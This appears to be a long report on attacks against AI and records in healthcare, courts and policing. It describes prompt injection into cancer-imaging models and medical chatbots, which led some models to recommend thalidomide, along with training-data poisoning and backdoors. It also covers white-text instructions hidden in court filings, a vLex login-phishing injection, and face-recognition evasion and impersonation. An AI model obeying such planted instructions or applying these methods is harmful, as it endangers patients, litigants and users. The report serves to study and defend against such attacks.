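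Mirsky and colleagues list ideology, politics, money, fame or attention, and revenge as motives for tampering with scans. The goals they connect with these motives include removing a political leader, influencing an election, taking somebody's job, sabotaging or faking research, insurance fraud, extortion, terrorism and murder. Some of these goals can be achieved even if the deception is later discovered. For example, if a candidate withdraws from an election because a scan shows cancer, a biopsy that finds no cancer a month later comes too late to affect the election.

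The radiologists in the experiment saw only the scans. Doctors would usually also know the patient's symptoms and have earlier scans or blood tests, and a biopsy would expose a false tumour. Mirsky and colleagues respond that doctors sometimes treat patients based on a scan alone. Removing a tumour is probably the more dangerous attack, because doctors who see a clean scan have no reason to order the test that would reveal the fraud.

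### Instructions hidden in the input

Language models that can read images are easier to attack, because an attacker can write instructions on the scan. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) asked four models to describe images from 18 patients with confirmed and visually obvious cancers. The images included CT scans, ultrasound images, skin photographs and microscope slides. In 594 attacks, the researchers added an instruction to report that the organ looked healthy, placing it in the text of the prompt, in the image itself or in an earlier image in the same conversation.

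| Model | Cancers missed without the instruction | Cancers missed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Some of the instructions were tiny or nearly the same colour as the background, so a person would easily overlook them. These worked about as well as visible ones on GPT-4o and Reka Core. Faint text worked much worse on the two Claude models, perhaps because they had trouble reading it.

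Clusmann and colleagues tried three defences: reminding the model to follow the highest ethical standards, having a second copy of the model check the first one's answer and search the image for malicious content, and combining the two. None of these helped Claude 3, GPT-4o or Reka Core. The ethical reminder reduced successful attacks on Claude 3.5 from 64.8% to 27.8%, a rate that a hospital could still hardly accept.

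These models performed poorly even without an attack, missing between 17% and 41% of cancers that the researchers had chosen for being obvious. All 18 patients had cancer, so the experiment did not test whether hidden text can make a model report a tumour in a healthy person.

The attack is realistic, though, because hospitals routinely receive scans from outside clinics on discs or through shared servers, and someone who handles a scan on the way could add the text.

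Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, studied chatbots that advise patients. They scripted 12 consultations, including one with a pregnant woman suffering from nausea, and ran each three times on GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. Partway through, software added hidden instructions to the patient's message. Some used details of the patient's condition to make a bad treatment seem reasonable, while others cited invented research or clinical guidelines.

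The models gave unsafe advice in 102 of 108 dialogues with injected text, compared with 4 of 108 without it. In 75 of the 108 attacked dialogues, the unsafe recommendation was still there two turns later. Claude 3 Haiku refused all three times to recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to the pregnant patient. The other two models recommended it every time.

In October 2025 the team tried a refined version of the thalidomide attack on three of the best models then available. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each recommended the drug in 5 of 5 runs, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in 4 of 5. None recommended it without the injection. Five runs per model are too few to rank the models, but enough to show that their safeguards could fail on one of the best-known dangers in medicine.

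It is less clear what a real attacker would gain from this. The follow-up simulated malicious code in the patient's browser, which altered the message before it reached the model. An attacker who controls the browser could instead rewrite the model's answer before the patient reads it, and Lee and colleagues list altered responses among the possible attacks. Even a model that ignored every injected instruction would not protect the patient from this attacker.

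Injecting the prompt has some advantages over rewriting the answer. The model adapts the bad advice to the patient's next question, and the company's logs would record its own model giving that advice, which could mislead investigators. But the attacker could instead use a different model to write convincing replies. The browser experiment is therefore better evidence about the models' safeguards than about how much extra danger patients face.

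Those safeguards matter more when an attacker controls only part of the model's input, such as a referral letter. Lee and colleagues warn about systems that retrieve text from health records, but they tested injections into the patient's own messages. The same injection might affect the model less in the middle of a long record.

In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) assumed a more powerful attacker and gave models real patient notes together with malicious instructions. The share of cases in which GPT-4o recommended vaccination fell from 88% to 6%, and the share in which it suggested dangerous drug combinations rose from 1% to 61%. Someone who writes the standing instructions for a hospital's software, such as an employee of the hospital or its vendor, would be best placed to carry out this attack.

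### Poisoned medical knowledge

Developers train language models on text from the web, where anyone can publish. In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, Alber and colleagues tested how much false text it would take to make a model's medical answers more harmful. According to NYU Langone, the team's institution, they planted AI-written misinformation in the Pile, a popular training dataset. Corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data significantly increased the risk of harmful output, and standard medical benchmarks did not reveal the poisoned models.

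Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* describes a test in which researchers replaced one million of 100 billion tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes, with misinformation about vaccines. This took 2,000 articles and led to 4.8% more harmful content. The effect was modest but took little effort to produce, and a developer who relied on benchmarks would have missed it.

The team also proposed a filter that checks a model's output against a knowledge graph, a database of established medical relationships. In a simulation it caught 91.9% of the harmful content from poisoned models, so roughly one harmful output in 12 got through. That figure does not measure how often the filter would reject correct advice, which would matter to a busy doctor.

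Someone with access to a finished model can make it give false information by changing its weights, without poisoning the training data. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (2024), Han and colleagues altered 1.1% of a model's weights to plant false biomedical facts. The model repeated the errors but performed as well as before on other biomedical tasks.

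Researchers disagree about how many poisoned training examples an attacker needs. Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, reviewed 41 security studies and concluded that 100 to 500 are enough, regardless of the training set's size. In the image-classifier experiments they cite, which used training sets of 10,000 to a million images, this many examples installed backdoors that worked on 70% to 95% of images containing the trigger. These were laboratory tests, mostly on everyday pictures, with some medical images.

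Abtahi and colleagues' most alarming example is a hypothetical attack in which an insider adds 250 poisoned images to a training set of a million, and the resulting model misses early lung cancers in particular demographic groups for years before anybody finds out. They based this scenario on the laboratory results. Their estimate that such attacks would commonly go undetected for 6 to 12 months is also a judgement rather than a measurement.

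In another of their scenarios, several hundred impostors visit doctors and report scripted symptoms. AI scribes write the false histories into health records, which the hospital later uses to train its diagnostic models. The authors think this could cost as little as $20,000, but they rate their confidence in it as low and know of no precedent.

They explain that a small number of examples is enough because the model sees each one repeatedly. A model usually goes through its training data several times, so seeing the attacker's 250 examples three to five times each gives it 750 to 1,250 exposures, regardless of how much clean data there is.

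Yang and colleagues found that their attack needed many more poisoned examples. They fine-tuned existing models (gave them extra training) on data with varying proportions of bad medical advice. The harmful behaviour grew as the proportion rose, and for unnecessary CT scans and X-rays it levelled off only when about 75% of the examples were bad.

The two findings may be compatible because the attacks have different aims. A backdoor attack trains a model to respond to a rare trigger, and the clean examples do not counteract this training because they do not contain the trigger. An attacker who wants to worsen the advice for everyone has to outweigh the clean examples. If this explanation is right, a few hundred poisoned examples might be enough to harm a narrow group of patients but not to ruin a model's advice in general.

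Benchmark scores again gave little sign of the poisoning. After Yang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to discourage vaccination, it scored 78.9% on a set of medical exam questions, compared with 81.9% for a version trained on clean data. In Llama 3.3, an open model, they found that poisoned training left unusually large values in some weights. Shrinking these values reduced the success rate of the X-ray attack from 100% to 72%, but was less effective on other tasks. This defence is also of no use to a hospital that cannot inspect the weights.

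Abtahi and colleagues propose a defence called MEDLEY, which does not require access to the models' weights. A hospital would run several different models on the same cases and look for unusual patterns of disagreement. If an attacker had poisoned one vendor's model, for example, that model might suddenly start disagreeing with the others about patients from one group. The hospital would first need to know how often the models normally disagree, since even expert radiologists differ on around 3% to 5% of cases. The authors say that none of their proposed set-ups has been validated, and they have not assessed the cost or the number of false alarms.

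They also favour models that produce results a clinician can check. Their example is Dynasmile, a dental system that converts a video of a smile into 13 facial landmarks and eight measurements. If poisoning made it produce an anatomically impossible face, a simple check would catch the error, but it would miss a smaller error that kept the face plausible.

### Newer models and agents

Newer models have superseded all of the language models in these experiments, including the three in Lee and colleagues' follow-up. The failure rates therefore do not show how often the models on sale in October 2026 would fail.

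These studies also give little reason to expect that newer models are automatically safer. Yang and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 was more susceptible than the Llama 2 models, and that GPT-4o was no more robust than GPT-4. Clusmann and colleagues were more hopeful about training, and suggest that the ethical reminder worked on Claude 3.5 because its developer had put years of research into making models behave well.

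An AI agent that works through a patient's health record is harder to protect than a chatbot because it may open notes, letters and web pages that no doctor has checked. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, a commentary from August 2026, argues that for tools which retrieve documents or act as agents, injected instructions are often a more pressing risk than poisoned training data. That seems right, because a single planted letter can manipulate a model already in use, whereas poisoning has to happen before or during training. The commentary recommends isolating retrieved material and checking where it came from.

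The commentary does not test an agent. The experiments by Clusmann, Lee and Yang measured how models respond to a prompt, an image or a conversation, so they do not show how often an agent in a hospital would follow an instruction hidden in a real record, or what it would do next.

### Would anyone bother?

A sceptic could accept all these results and still doubt that anyone would use the attacks. Criminals who break into hospitals usually want money, and ransomware, which locks an organisation's files until it pays, requires no knowledge of radiology. Someone who wants to hurt a particular patient could do so without a GAN, by deleting an allergy from the patient's record or changing the recorded blood group.

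The reply to the ransomware objection is fairly strong. Ransomware attackers have to reveal the attack to get paid, and the attack disrupts care for everybody, so ransomware is a poor tool for convincing one politician that she has cancer. Silent tampering can target a single patient while the hospital carries on as usual.

Attackers could also tamper with scans for extortion. Mirsky and colleagues describe an attacker who alters a few scans and demands payment for revealing which ones. Without reliable copies, the hospital would have to doubt every scan in its archive.

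Tampering with a patient's records is a better option for the attacker. Like altering a scan, it is silent and can target one person. Editing a radiologist's written report is much easier than generating a convincing tumour, and the doctor who ordered the scan might never open the images. Mirsky and colleagues cite a report that attributed 56% of cyberattacks in healthcare to insiders, some of whom would already be able to edit records.

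Changing a scan is worthwhile when a specialist will look at it, either a radiologist who has not yet written the report or a surgeon who will use the images to plan an operation. An adversarial example is useful in fewer situations, because the software's answer has to matter and anyone who sees the image has to trust that answer over their own reading. Prompt injection is probably the most practical attack on models, because it may require only a document or image that the hospital will accept from outside.

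None of these studies reports a confirmed attack on a diagnostic model in clinical use. Their evidence comes from experiments, simulations and hypothetical cases, and Abtahi and colleagues state that their scenarios are "not documented incidents". Such attacks may still have happened without being detected. If someone removed a tumour from a scan, the result would look like an ordinary missed diagnosis, and investigators would have little reason to suspect tampering.

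An authentic copy of the scan could settle the question. The standard file format for medical images lets a scanner add a digital signature, which would reveal any later change. However, Mirsky and colleagues had not seen a hospital image archive use this feature when they published their study in 2019.

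## Can a court's decision be tampered with?

In 2026, judges in Brazil and the United States punished litigants or their lawyers for hiding instructions to AI in court filings. None of the attempts described below is known to have changed a ruling. They used the simplest form of prompt injection, white text on a white page. A person can't see this text, but most AI tools can read it because they extract the characters stored in a file and ignore their colour.

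### The first fine

A machine operator in the Brazilian state of Pará sued a farm owner for about R$842,500 over three years of unregistered work. The operator's two lawyers hid an instruction in the opening petition for any AI to contest the petition superficially and not challenge the documents, whatever other commands the AI received. On 12 May 2026, Judge Luiz Carlos de Araújo Santos Júnior of a labour court in Parauapebas fined the lawyers 10% of the amount claimed, about R$84,000 or $16,000.

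The wording suggests that the lawyers were mainly targeting the employer's side. The defendant contests a petition, so the instruction makes most sense if it was written for a tool drafting the employer's defence. The judge thought it was meant for AI used by either the employer or the court, and that it could have led to a compromised draft judgment. The employer never responded to the claim, so there was no defence to weaken, and the worker won part of what he asked for.

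The lawyers deny trying to manipulate the judge. According to Tarde's *Advogadas são condenadas e afastadas após uso de IA em ação judicial*, they said they were trying to protect their client from the AI. That is hard to reconcile with an instruction that called only for weak opposition. One of the lawyers also said she worked in other areas of law and had no access to the file before the ruling.

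Accounts differ on who found the text. Lerer, in *When Text Became a Weapon*, credits a clerk who changed the font colour. Sagin, in *Quando a petição vira armadilha* ("When the petition becomes a trap"), says the court noticed anomalies in the document's form. TNOnline's *Advogadas são multadas por tentativa de manipular IA para obter vantagem* reports that, according to the ruling, Galileu raised an alert and blocked the text. Galileu is an AI system that Brazilian labour courts use to analyse filings and draft decisions.

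Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection* quotes the ruling in translation. The judge wrote that the court identified the white text "while processing the initial complaint through that system", meaning Galileu, and read it after changing the font colour. Most likely, then, Galileu raised an alert and a person uncovered the words. The regional tribunal gave much the same account, although it has an interest in presenting its software as effective.

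Santos Júnior held that the offence was complete as soon as the lawyers filed the document, so it did not matter whether any AI had read or obeyed the instruction. Brazil's code of civil procedure allows a fine of up to 20% of the claim for an affront to the dignity of justice. Santos Júnior set the fine at 10%, partly because the instruction had done no concrete harm.

The code normally protects lawyers' independence by leaving their discipline to the bar. Sagin quotes the judge as saying that a lawyer who becomes an "agent of sabotage" of the judicial system loses this protection. He spared the client, who had no part in drafting the petition. The state bar suspended both lawyers for 30 days, and they hope to get the fine overturned.

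### Bahia and beyond

A second Brazilian case provides better evidence of what Galileu can do, because the judges described step by step how the hidden instruction was found. A delivery rider in Bahia had appealed to the regional labour court, TRT-5, over unpaid overtime and other claims. The last page of the appeal contained an instruction to grant every request, written in white text on a white background just below the lawyer's name.

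Galileu issued an alert for "anomalous imperative behaviour" and highlighted two words of the order, the Portuguese for "in this appeal". Staff copied the text into Microsoft Word, which revealed the whole sentence. The court's technology department confirmed the finding.

The lawyer dated the appeal 6 May 2026, six days before the Parauapebas ruling, so he can't have got the idea from news of that case. OECD's *Lawyer Sanctioned for Prompt Injection Attempt to Manipulate Court AI System* also records the incident. The court fined the lawyer 10% of the value of the case plus R$30,000, and reported him to the bar, the federal police and federal prosecutors. The judge in charge of the appeal wanted to fine the rider too, but her two colleagues outvoted her because he had taken no part.

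The court then ignored the hidden instruction and decided the appeal on the evidence. It rejected a company manager's testimony as biased and awarded the rider overtime that the first judge had refused. The rider's lawyer had risked a criminal investigation by trying to rig the appeal, which succeeded at least in part on its merits.

Other fines followed. In June a judge in the state of Paraíba fined a lawyer about R$32,800 for inserting hidden commands, according to PB Agora's *Advogado é multado em quase R$ 33 mil por inserir comandos ocultos* (2026). Maia (2026), in *Moraes multa advogado do 8 de janeiro por uso de prompt injection*, reports that Alexandre de Moraes, a justice of Brazil's Supreme Court, fined a lawyer R$5,000 for using prompt injection. The lawyer's client was accused over the attempted coup of 8 January 2023.

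These cases can't show how often hidden instructions work, because a successful injection would not have led to a fine. The lawyers in Pará and Bahia also used a method anyone can expose by copying a page into a word processor. Lerer, who writes mainly about Argentina, knows of no court there with a procedure for detecting better-hidden instructions, so nobody can tell whether Argentine litigants are using them.

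### A secret message to the judge

In November 2025 Scott Schlegel, an appeals judge in Louisiana, asked whether litigants would start using prompt injection against the AI tools courts were adopting. He hoped he was wrong to worry, according to an article by the law firm Jones Walker on Mondaq. The first American sanction for this came nine months later.

Matthew Elliott, representing himself, sued the New York Bariatric Group in Connecticut over access to health records, among other complaints. On 24 July 2026 he filed a motion for a default judgment, which a court can grant when the other side fails to respond properly. In tiny white type, he told any AI reviewing the motion to agree with it. He also asked for the reversal of a clerk's earlier decision against him, according to Alston & Bird, a law firm that reproduces the text.

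The white text left blank gaps on the page. 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* reports that someone working for the court noticed the extra space. Bush and Gray (2026), in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*, identify that person as the judge, Walter Spader, who was reading the filings on paper. Connecticut's courts do not use AI to review filings, so there was no AI for the instruction to influence. Spader denied the motion.

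He also warned Elliott not to conceal text again. Elliott kept hiding messages, although these were jokes rather than instructions to an AI. On the morning of the hearing, he filed a greeting saying he hoped the reader couldn't see it.

Elliott said he had been auditing the court because some of its orders consisted only of the word "denied", and he wanted to know whether anybody was reading his filings. He told 404 Media that either no AI would read the instruction, or an AI would read it and the audit would have worked. He left out the possibility that an AI would obey the instruction and a clerk would rely on the answer. An honest audit could also have used a neutral instruction instead of asking for a result in his favour. Spader did not believe the explanation.

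On 6 August Spader sanctioned Elliott, comparing the hidden text to an ex parte communication, in which one side contacts the judge without the other side's knowledge. Courts forbid this because the opponent can't answer an argument they never see. He also asked readers to imagine a party using an automated agent to communicate secretly with a juror during a trial.

The comparison explains why an attempt is wrong even if it fails. A private letter to a judge is improper whether or not the judge opens it, and Spader reasoned likewise that "the wrong lies in the attempt". A hidden instruction is worse than a letter in one respect, because a judge who relies on a manipulated summary does not know that anyone has contacted the court and so cannot show the message to the other side, as they could with a letter.

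The comparison to whispering to the judge works less well when the target is the opponent's software, as it may have been in Parauapebas. That is more like bribing the other side's paralegal to do a poor job. Spader's broader principle, that what the court and the opponent see in a filing should be what the filer wrote, covers both situations.

Spader had to rely on such principles because no rule addressed the conduct. Connecticut had adopted a rule on AI in June 2026, but it requires people to verify what a tool produces, to catch errors such as invented cases. *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026) quotes Spader's observation that such a rule does not cover somebody who manipulates the input. He therefore used the court's inherent authority over its own proceedings. He found no American precedent, according to another law firm's summary on Mondaq, and cited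 the Parauapebas ruling instead.

Spader had used Google's Gemini to translate that ruling and a Westlaw AI tool to check his legal authorities. A court that does not run AI on filings may still use it for other work, and is protected only while staff keep the filings out of those tools.

The penalty was mild. Elliott can continue his case but must file on paper, which Alston & Bird say will prevent further injections. He objected that courts scan paper filings and that pale grey text could still show up in the scan. His objection has some merit, because software that reads characters from a scanned image can't recover pure white text but might pick up faint grey. However, a clerk would have a chance to notice the grey text on paper first.

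### When a model reads the text

None of these rulings shows what an AI would have done with the hidden text if nobody had intervened. 404 Media uploaded Elliott's motion to ChatGPT and asked for a decision. ChatGPT ruled against the motion and, when asked about injections, replied that it had noticed the hidden text and ignored it. The result suggests that current chatbots can resist a crude instruction, but this was a single informal test on a motion that a human judge also rejected. A model's description of its own reasoning is also weak evidence.

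The Jones Walker article describes a more careful attack that succeeded in December 2025. The security company PromptArmor tested Vincent, an AI assistant on the legal research platform vLex, which more than 200,000 law firms, bar associations and governments use. The researchers hid text in a document and disguised it as a quotation from a witness. They then asked Vincent to extract the document's direct quotations, an ordinary task for a lawyer preparing a case.

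Vincent included the planted text in its answer, along with a web address that the researchers controlled. The platform displayed this answer as a working web page, so a fake vLex login screen appeared over the conversation. An attacker would have received anything the user typed into it. The researchers found that more complex attacks could also steal data without the user clicking anything. They reported the flaw, and vLex fixed it.

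The attack worked partly because a tool that extracts quotations is supposed to copy text from the document. The planted passage therefore did not need to override the user's request, unlike the commands in Brazil and Connecticut. A filter designed to detect commands might miss a passage that reads like testimony.

Jones Walker conclude that the courtroom injections were by far the least dangerous of these incidents, since a stolen password can expose a user's whole account. That is true of the harm to a law firm. But PromptArmor's test shows only that planted text can get through a professional legal tool. It does not show that such text can win a case, because PromptArmor did not try to change a legal conclusion.

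In *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran tested what sways a model acting as a judge. They gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier study. They varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Sympathy influenced the human judges but had little effect on GPT-4o, which followed precedent much more closely.

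The model was therefore better than the judges at disregarding one kind of legally irrelevant text. The study did not include hidden instructions, and GPT-4o is now an old model. But if newer models behave similarly, someone trying to manipulate a decision would do better to insert a false precedent than a sad story. A false precedent is easier to check, but someone still has to look it up.

### Rulings that a human signs

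Brazilian courts do not let AI decide cases. A 2025 resolution of the National Council of Justice, which oversees the judiciary, limits AI to an auxiliary role and leaves the judge fully responsible. São Paulo's state court requires human review of everything its AI tools produce, according to the law firm Elias Matias Advogados. But an attacker can still influence a ruling through the material that reaches the judge. In an official note on the Brazilian courts, CIJMG (2026) warns that hidden prompts can affect both case summaries and draft decisions.

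A distorted summary is probably the hardest kind of tampering for a judge to notice. Suppose an employer files 300 pages of payroll records and hides in them an instruction for the summarising software to leave out the overtime sheets. The judge can check every sentence of the one-page summary against the file and find no mistake. She would discover the omission only by reading the 300 pages, which the summary was supposed to save her from doing.

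Sorting tools influence which legal question a court believes an appeal raises. Since 2018 Brazil's Supreme Court has used a system called Victor to group appeals by constitutional theme. If such a tool put an appeal under the wrong theme, the court might apply a precedent on a different issue. Keywords hidden in an appeal might change the category a simple text classifier assigns, but hidden instructions would probably have little effect because such a classifier does not follow instructions.

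A draft has the most direct influence, because it contains a proposed result. How easily a judge would notice the manipulation depends on what the attacker asked for. The Bahia lawyer wanted the court to grant everything, and a draft that did so would have invited questions because it contradicted the first judge's decision on every point. A request to treat one witness as slightly more credible would produce a draft that looks much like an honest one.

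The size of the Brazilian system makes routine checking difficult. Sagin reports that by 2023 the national database of court files held about 144 million cases and 3.6 billion documents, all converted to plain text for use by AI. But the conversion keeps any hidden words, so a later audit could search for them.

Sagin, who chairs a state bar committee on AI, warns colleagues against assuming that court software catches hidden text automatically. He thinks, based on the public documentation, that the protection comes mainly from human review and audit logs. The Bahia alert shows that Galileu can detect some injections, but two crude examples are little evidence that it would catch subtler ones.

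A judge who uses no AI can still give a distorted ruling if one of the lawyers relied on a manipulated tool. Smith (2026), in *Mitigating The Risks Of Prompt Injection*, argues that the opposing lawyer is the person most likely to put a filing through AI. If a hidden instruction makes that lawyer's software overlook a forged contract, the lawyer may never dispute it, leaving the judge with an unchallenged document. Screening in the court's own systems would not supply the missing argument.

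Smith thinks it is easy to overstate the danger from documents that parties must disclose to each other, since most of them predate the dispute. Witness statements, expert reports and letters written for the case are riskier. Software providers told him they treat uploaded documents as untrusted, but admitted that no system can certify a document as free of injections.

It isn't clear what the losing party could do about a tampered decision. Sagin suggests that proof of contamination could support an argument for annulling the decision under Brazilian law. To get that proof, the losing party would first have to suspect tampering, then obtain the original file and probably the tool's logs. Suing the judge is unlikely to work in the United States. Tom's Hardware reports that a litigant sued a state judge for allegedly having AI write her entire ruling, and a federal court held that judicial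 immunity protected the judge.

### Changing the court's records

Someone who can get into a court's computers does not have to manipulate a model. In August 2025 the US federal judiciary acknowledged sophisticated and persistent attacks on its case management system, which stores filings from across the country, including sealed ones. Politico reported that the intruders might have exposed the identities of confidential informants. The New York Times then reported that investigators had found evidence that Russia was at least partly responsible.

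The intruders' theft of information, which could by itself get an informant killed, is better established than any tampering with records. One of Politico's anonymous sources said that about a dozen dockets in one district had been tampered with, but another knew of no tampering. In its public statement, the judiciary promised stronger protection for sensitive documents and did not mention altered records.

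A docket is the official list of filings and orders in a case. Forging an entry is risky because both sides usually receive copies of what the court issues, and a lawyer who finds an unfamiliar order will ask about it. A criminal-history file has fewer regular readers. As the earlier calculation for an invented defendant showed, one false prior record can move a risk score past the detention threshold. At sentencing, the judge may also read the criminal history directly, so a forged conviction could lengthen a sentence even in a court that uses no risk score.

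The reports on the federal intrusion did not link it to a forged conviction, a changed score or a different sentence, so it is not a documented attack on sentencing. Deleting a real conviction would be harder to expose than adding a false one, because the defendant would benefit from keeping quiet and the prosecutor would notice only if another copy of the record survived.

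## Can police systems be made to name the wrong person or miss the right one?

Police systems take in far more material from strangers than court systems do. A street camera films whoever walks past, a plate reader photographs every passing car, and an emergency operator answers anyone who calls. Someone who wants police to miss a wanted man or suspect an innocent one therefore often needs no inside access. In experiments, hiding from face recognition has been easier than passing for a chosen person. But the easiest way to get an innocent person named is probably to give police a false picture or report, which the software then processes correctly.

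### How a face search works

A neural network converts each photograph of a face into a vector, often a list of 512 numbers. Its developers train it so that two pictures of the same person give vectors that point in nearly the same direction. A common way to compare two vectors *a* and *b* is cosine similarity,

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*b*ₙ) / (|*a*| |*b*|),

where |*a*| and |*b*| are the lengths of the vectors. The result is 1 if they point in the same direction and close to 0 for unrelated faces.

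The software compares the probe image's vector with that of every face in the gallery and ranks the faces by score. A threshold determines which scores count as matches. London's Metropolitan Police used 0.6 for its live cameras in 2024–25, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. Vendors scale their scores differently, so the same threshold can be strict in one product and lax in another.

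Live facial recognition compares passers-by with a short watchlist of people police already want to find. When a similarity score passes the threshold, an officer can approach the person and check who they are. A retrospective search suggests a name for an unknown suspect from a gallery of millions. Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*, an opinion piece, points out that police must still establish whether that person was involved in the crime.

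Some retrospective searches set the threshold to zero, which NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) calls "investigation". The software returns the closest faces, however weak the resemblance, and a human examiner sorts through them. If the culprit is not in the gallery, every face returned belongs to the wrong person.

### What the error rates mean

Vendors often quote accuracy at a false match rate of one in a million, as ROC (2025), an American supplier, does for its results in a NIST test. That test is one-to-one, like a border gate that compares a traveller with a single earlier photograph. A police search makes one comparison for every photograph in the gallery. With ten million photographs, the expected number of false candidates is

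10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10.

If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false candidate is 1 − e⁻¹⁰, or more than 99.99%. The real number would vary, because some people have many lookalikes and some probe images are blurred.

Police can set a stricter threshold, and the best software still works well when they do. ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports that software from the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15% of people at a false positive identification rate of 0.001. At that rate, one search in a thousand for somebody who is not in the gallery returns a false candidate. Achieving this in a gallery of ten million would require a false match rate of about one in ten billion comparisons.

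British police forces successfully lobbied to keep using a biased facial recognition system after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects, according to Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The National Physical Laboratory tested the software behind Britain's national police search and found false positive identification rates of 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people, as Quinn reports for the technology site DIGIT. These rates came from a lower setting, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. It also says the Home Office has since bought a new algorithm with "no statistically significant" bias.

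An attacker could exploit such a gap. If someone deleted a culprit's photograph from the gallery, a search at that setting would wrongly suggest another person about once in 2,500 searches for a white culprit and once in 18 for a Black one.

Live cameras have a much better record. In the first three months of Western Australia's 2026 trial, police scanned 905,117 faces and got 209 alerts, 8 of them wrong, according to Qazinform's *Facial recognition trial leads to 79 arrests in Western Australia*. Police correctly reported an error rate of about 0.0009% of scans, but 3.8% of alerts were wrong. The final figures in the Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* are slightly better on both measures. Police in Essex, England, had one wrong alert in 38 deployments, according to Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital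 Barriers*.

| Deployment | Faces scanned | Alerts | Wrong alerts | Share of scans | Share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Australia, first three months | 905,117 | 209 | 8 | 0.0009% | 3.8% |
| Western Australia, full trial | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | 0.00065% | 3.1% |
| Essex, 2023 to early 2025 | 383,356 | 61 | 1 | 0.0003% | 1.6% |

The share of scans that produce a false alert is the chance that the camera will mistakenly flag a passer-by. An officer responding to an alert needs to know the share of alerts that are wrong, which depends heavily on how many wanted people walk past. The Australian cameras produced 283 correct alerts and 9 wrong ones. If a tenth as many people on the list had passed, with the same number of mistakes, only about 28 alerts would have been correct and nearly a quarter of all alerts would have been wrong.

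Bill Rowlings of Civil Liberties Australia argues that the error rate will be clear only when the 122 people arrested have been to court, and that it would be 50% if half were not convicted, according to Infobae's *En medio de un debate sobre privacidad, Australia Occidental arrestó a 122* (2026). That would confuse identification with guilt, since a court can acquit a man whom the camera recognised correctly. The police commissioner said that none of the nine people wrongly flagged was arrested.

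The watchlist held around 4,000 people, according to Biometric Update's *Western Australia's LFR trial draws criticism over privacy risks, limited consultation*. The trial therefore involved about 5.5 billion comparisons and produced one wrong alert for roughly every 600 million. At a false match rate of one in a million, police would have received about 5,500 wrong alerts.

Such a strict threshold makes it hard to pass for someone on the list, but easier for someone on the list to go undetected. The police's breakdown of results does not include the number of wanted people the cameras missed, so it would not show successful evasion.

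### Evading a match

A person who wants to avoid recognition only needs to push their match score below the threshold. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026), a paper on hiding from face recognition, calls this a dodging attack and distinguishes it from impersonation, in which the attacker also tries to match a specific person.

In *From Pixels to Reality*, Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026) tested dodging against a commercial face recognition camera whose model they could not inspect. They used three openly available models as substitutes to optimise a coloured pattern that would lower the similarity between images of a volunteer's face with and without it. The volunteer displayed the pattern on a smartphone held near the mouth.

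Five volunteers tried five patterns each, five times per pattern. The camera failed to identify them correctly in 56% of attempts with one version of the attack and 48% with another, compared with 24% to 28% for three earlier methods. A black, white or randomly patterned screen did not prevent recognition, so the failures were due to the attack patterns and not just to the phone covering part of the face.

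Researchers have also tried wearable disguises. The survey *Face De-Identification* (2026) traces these attacks to spectacle frames printed with optimised textures. It also describes three-dimensional face coverings that got past two mobile systems, two access control systems and four commercial services for detecting fake faces. But it still treats attacking unknown commercial systems without being able to send them test images as a central challenge. *Adversarial Camouflage* says that adversarial make-up has also proved hard to transfer to the real world.

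The phone experiment used a cooperative person in front of an access camera, a very different setting from a police van filming a crowd. A wanted man in Perth could have avoided the cameras more easily by taking another street, because Western Australia's police put up signs around them and promised to announce deployments on their website.

### Impersonating someone else

Impersonation is more dangerous to an innocent person than evasion, because police could place them somewhere they have never been. It is also harder, since the attacker has to move his face's vector close to one particular person's, while evasion only requires moving it away from that of his own stored photo.

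In *Ghost Attack*, Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026) tested an attack on face recognition that uses Pepper's ghost, a nineteenth-century stage illusion. They placed a pane of glass at an angle between a camera and a person's face, and laid a tablet showing the target's face flat on the table. The glass reflected the target's face towards the camera, which recorded a blend of the two faces. The attack needs no access to the face recognition model.

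Reported impersonation success rates are high, but mostly for outcomes other than matching the chosen target. Across five open models, at most 9.3% of video frames matched the target, even with a threshold loose enough for 5% of strangers to match. With a stricter threshold that let 1% of strangers match, the best result was 7.3%, and two of the five models never matched the target.

A live camera captures many frames, which improves the attacker's chances. At the 1% setting, one widely used model matched the target in at least one frame in 27 of the 100 videos. Another, ArcFace, never matched the target but matched 13.5% of frames to people uninvolved in the attack. Such a false match might be enough for a criminal, though he could not choose whom police would suspect.

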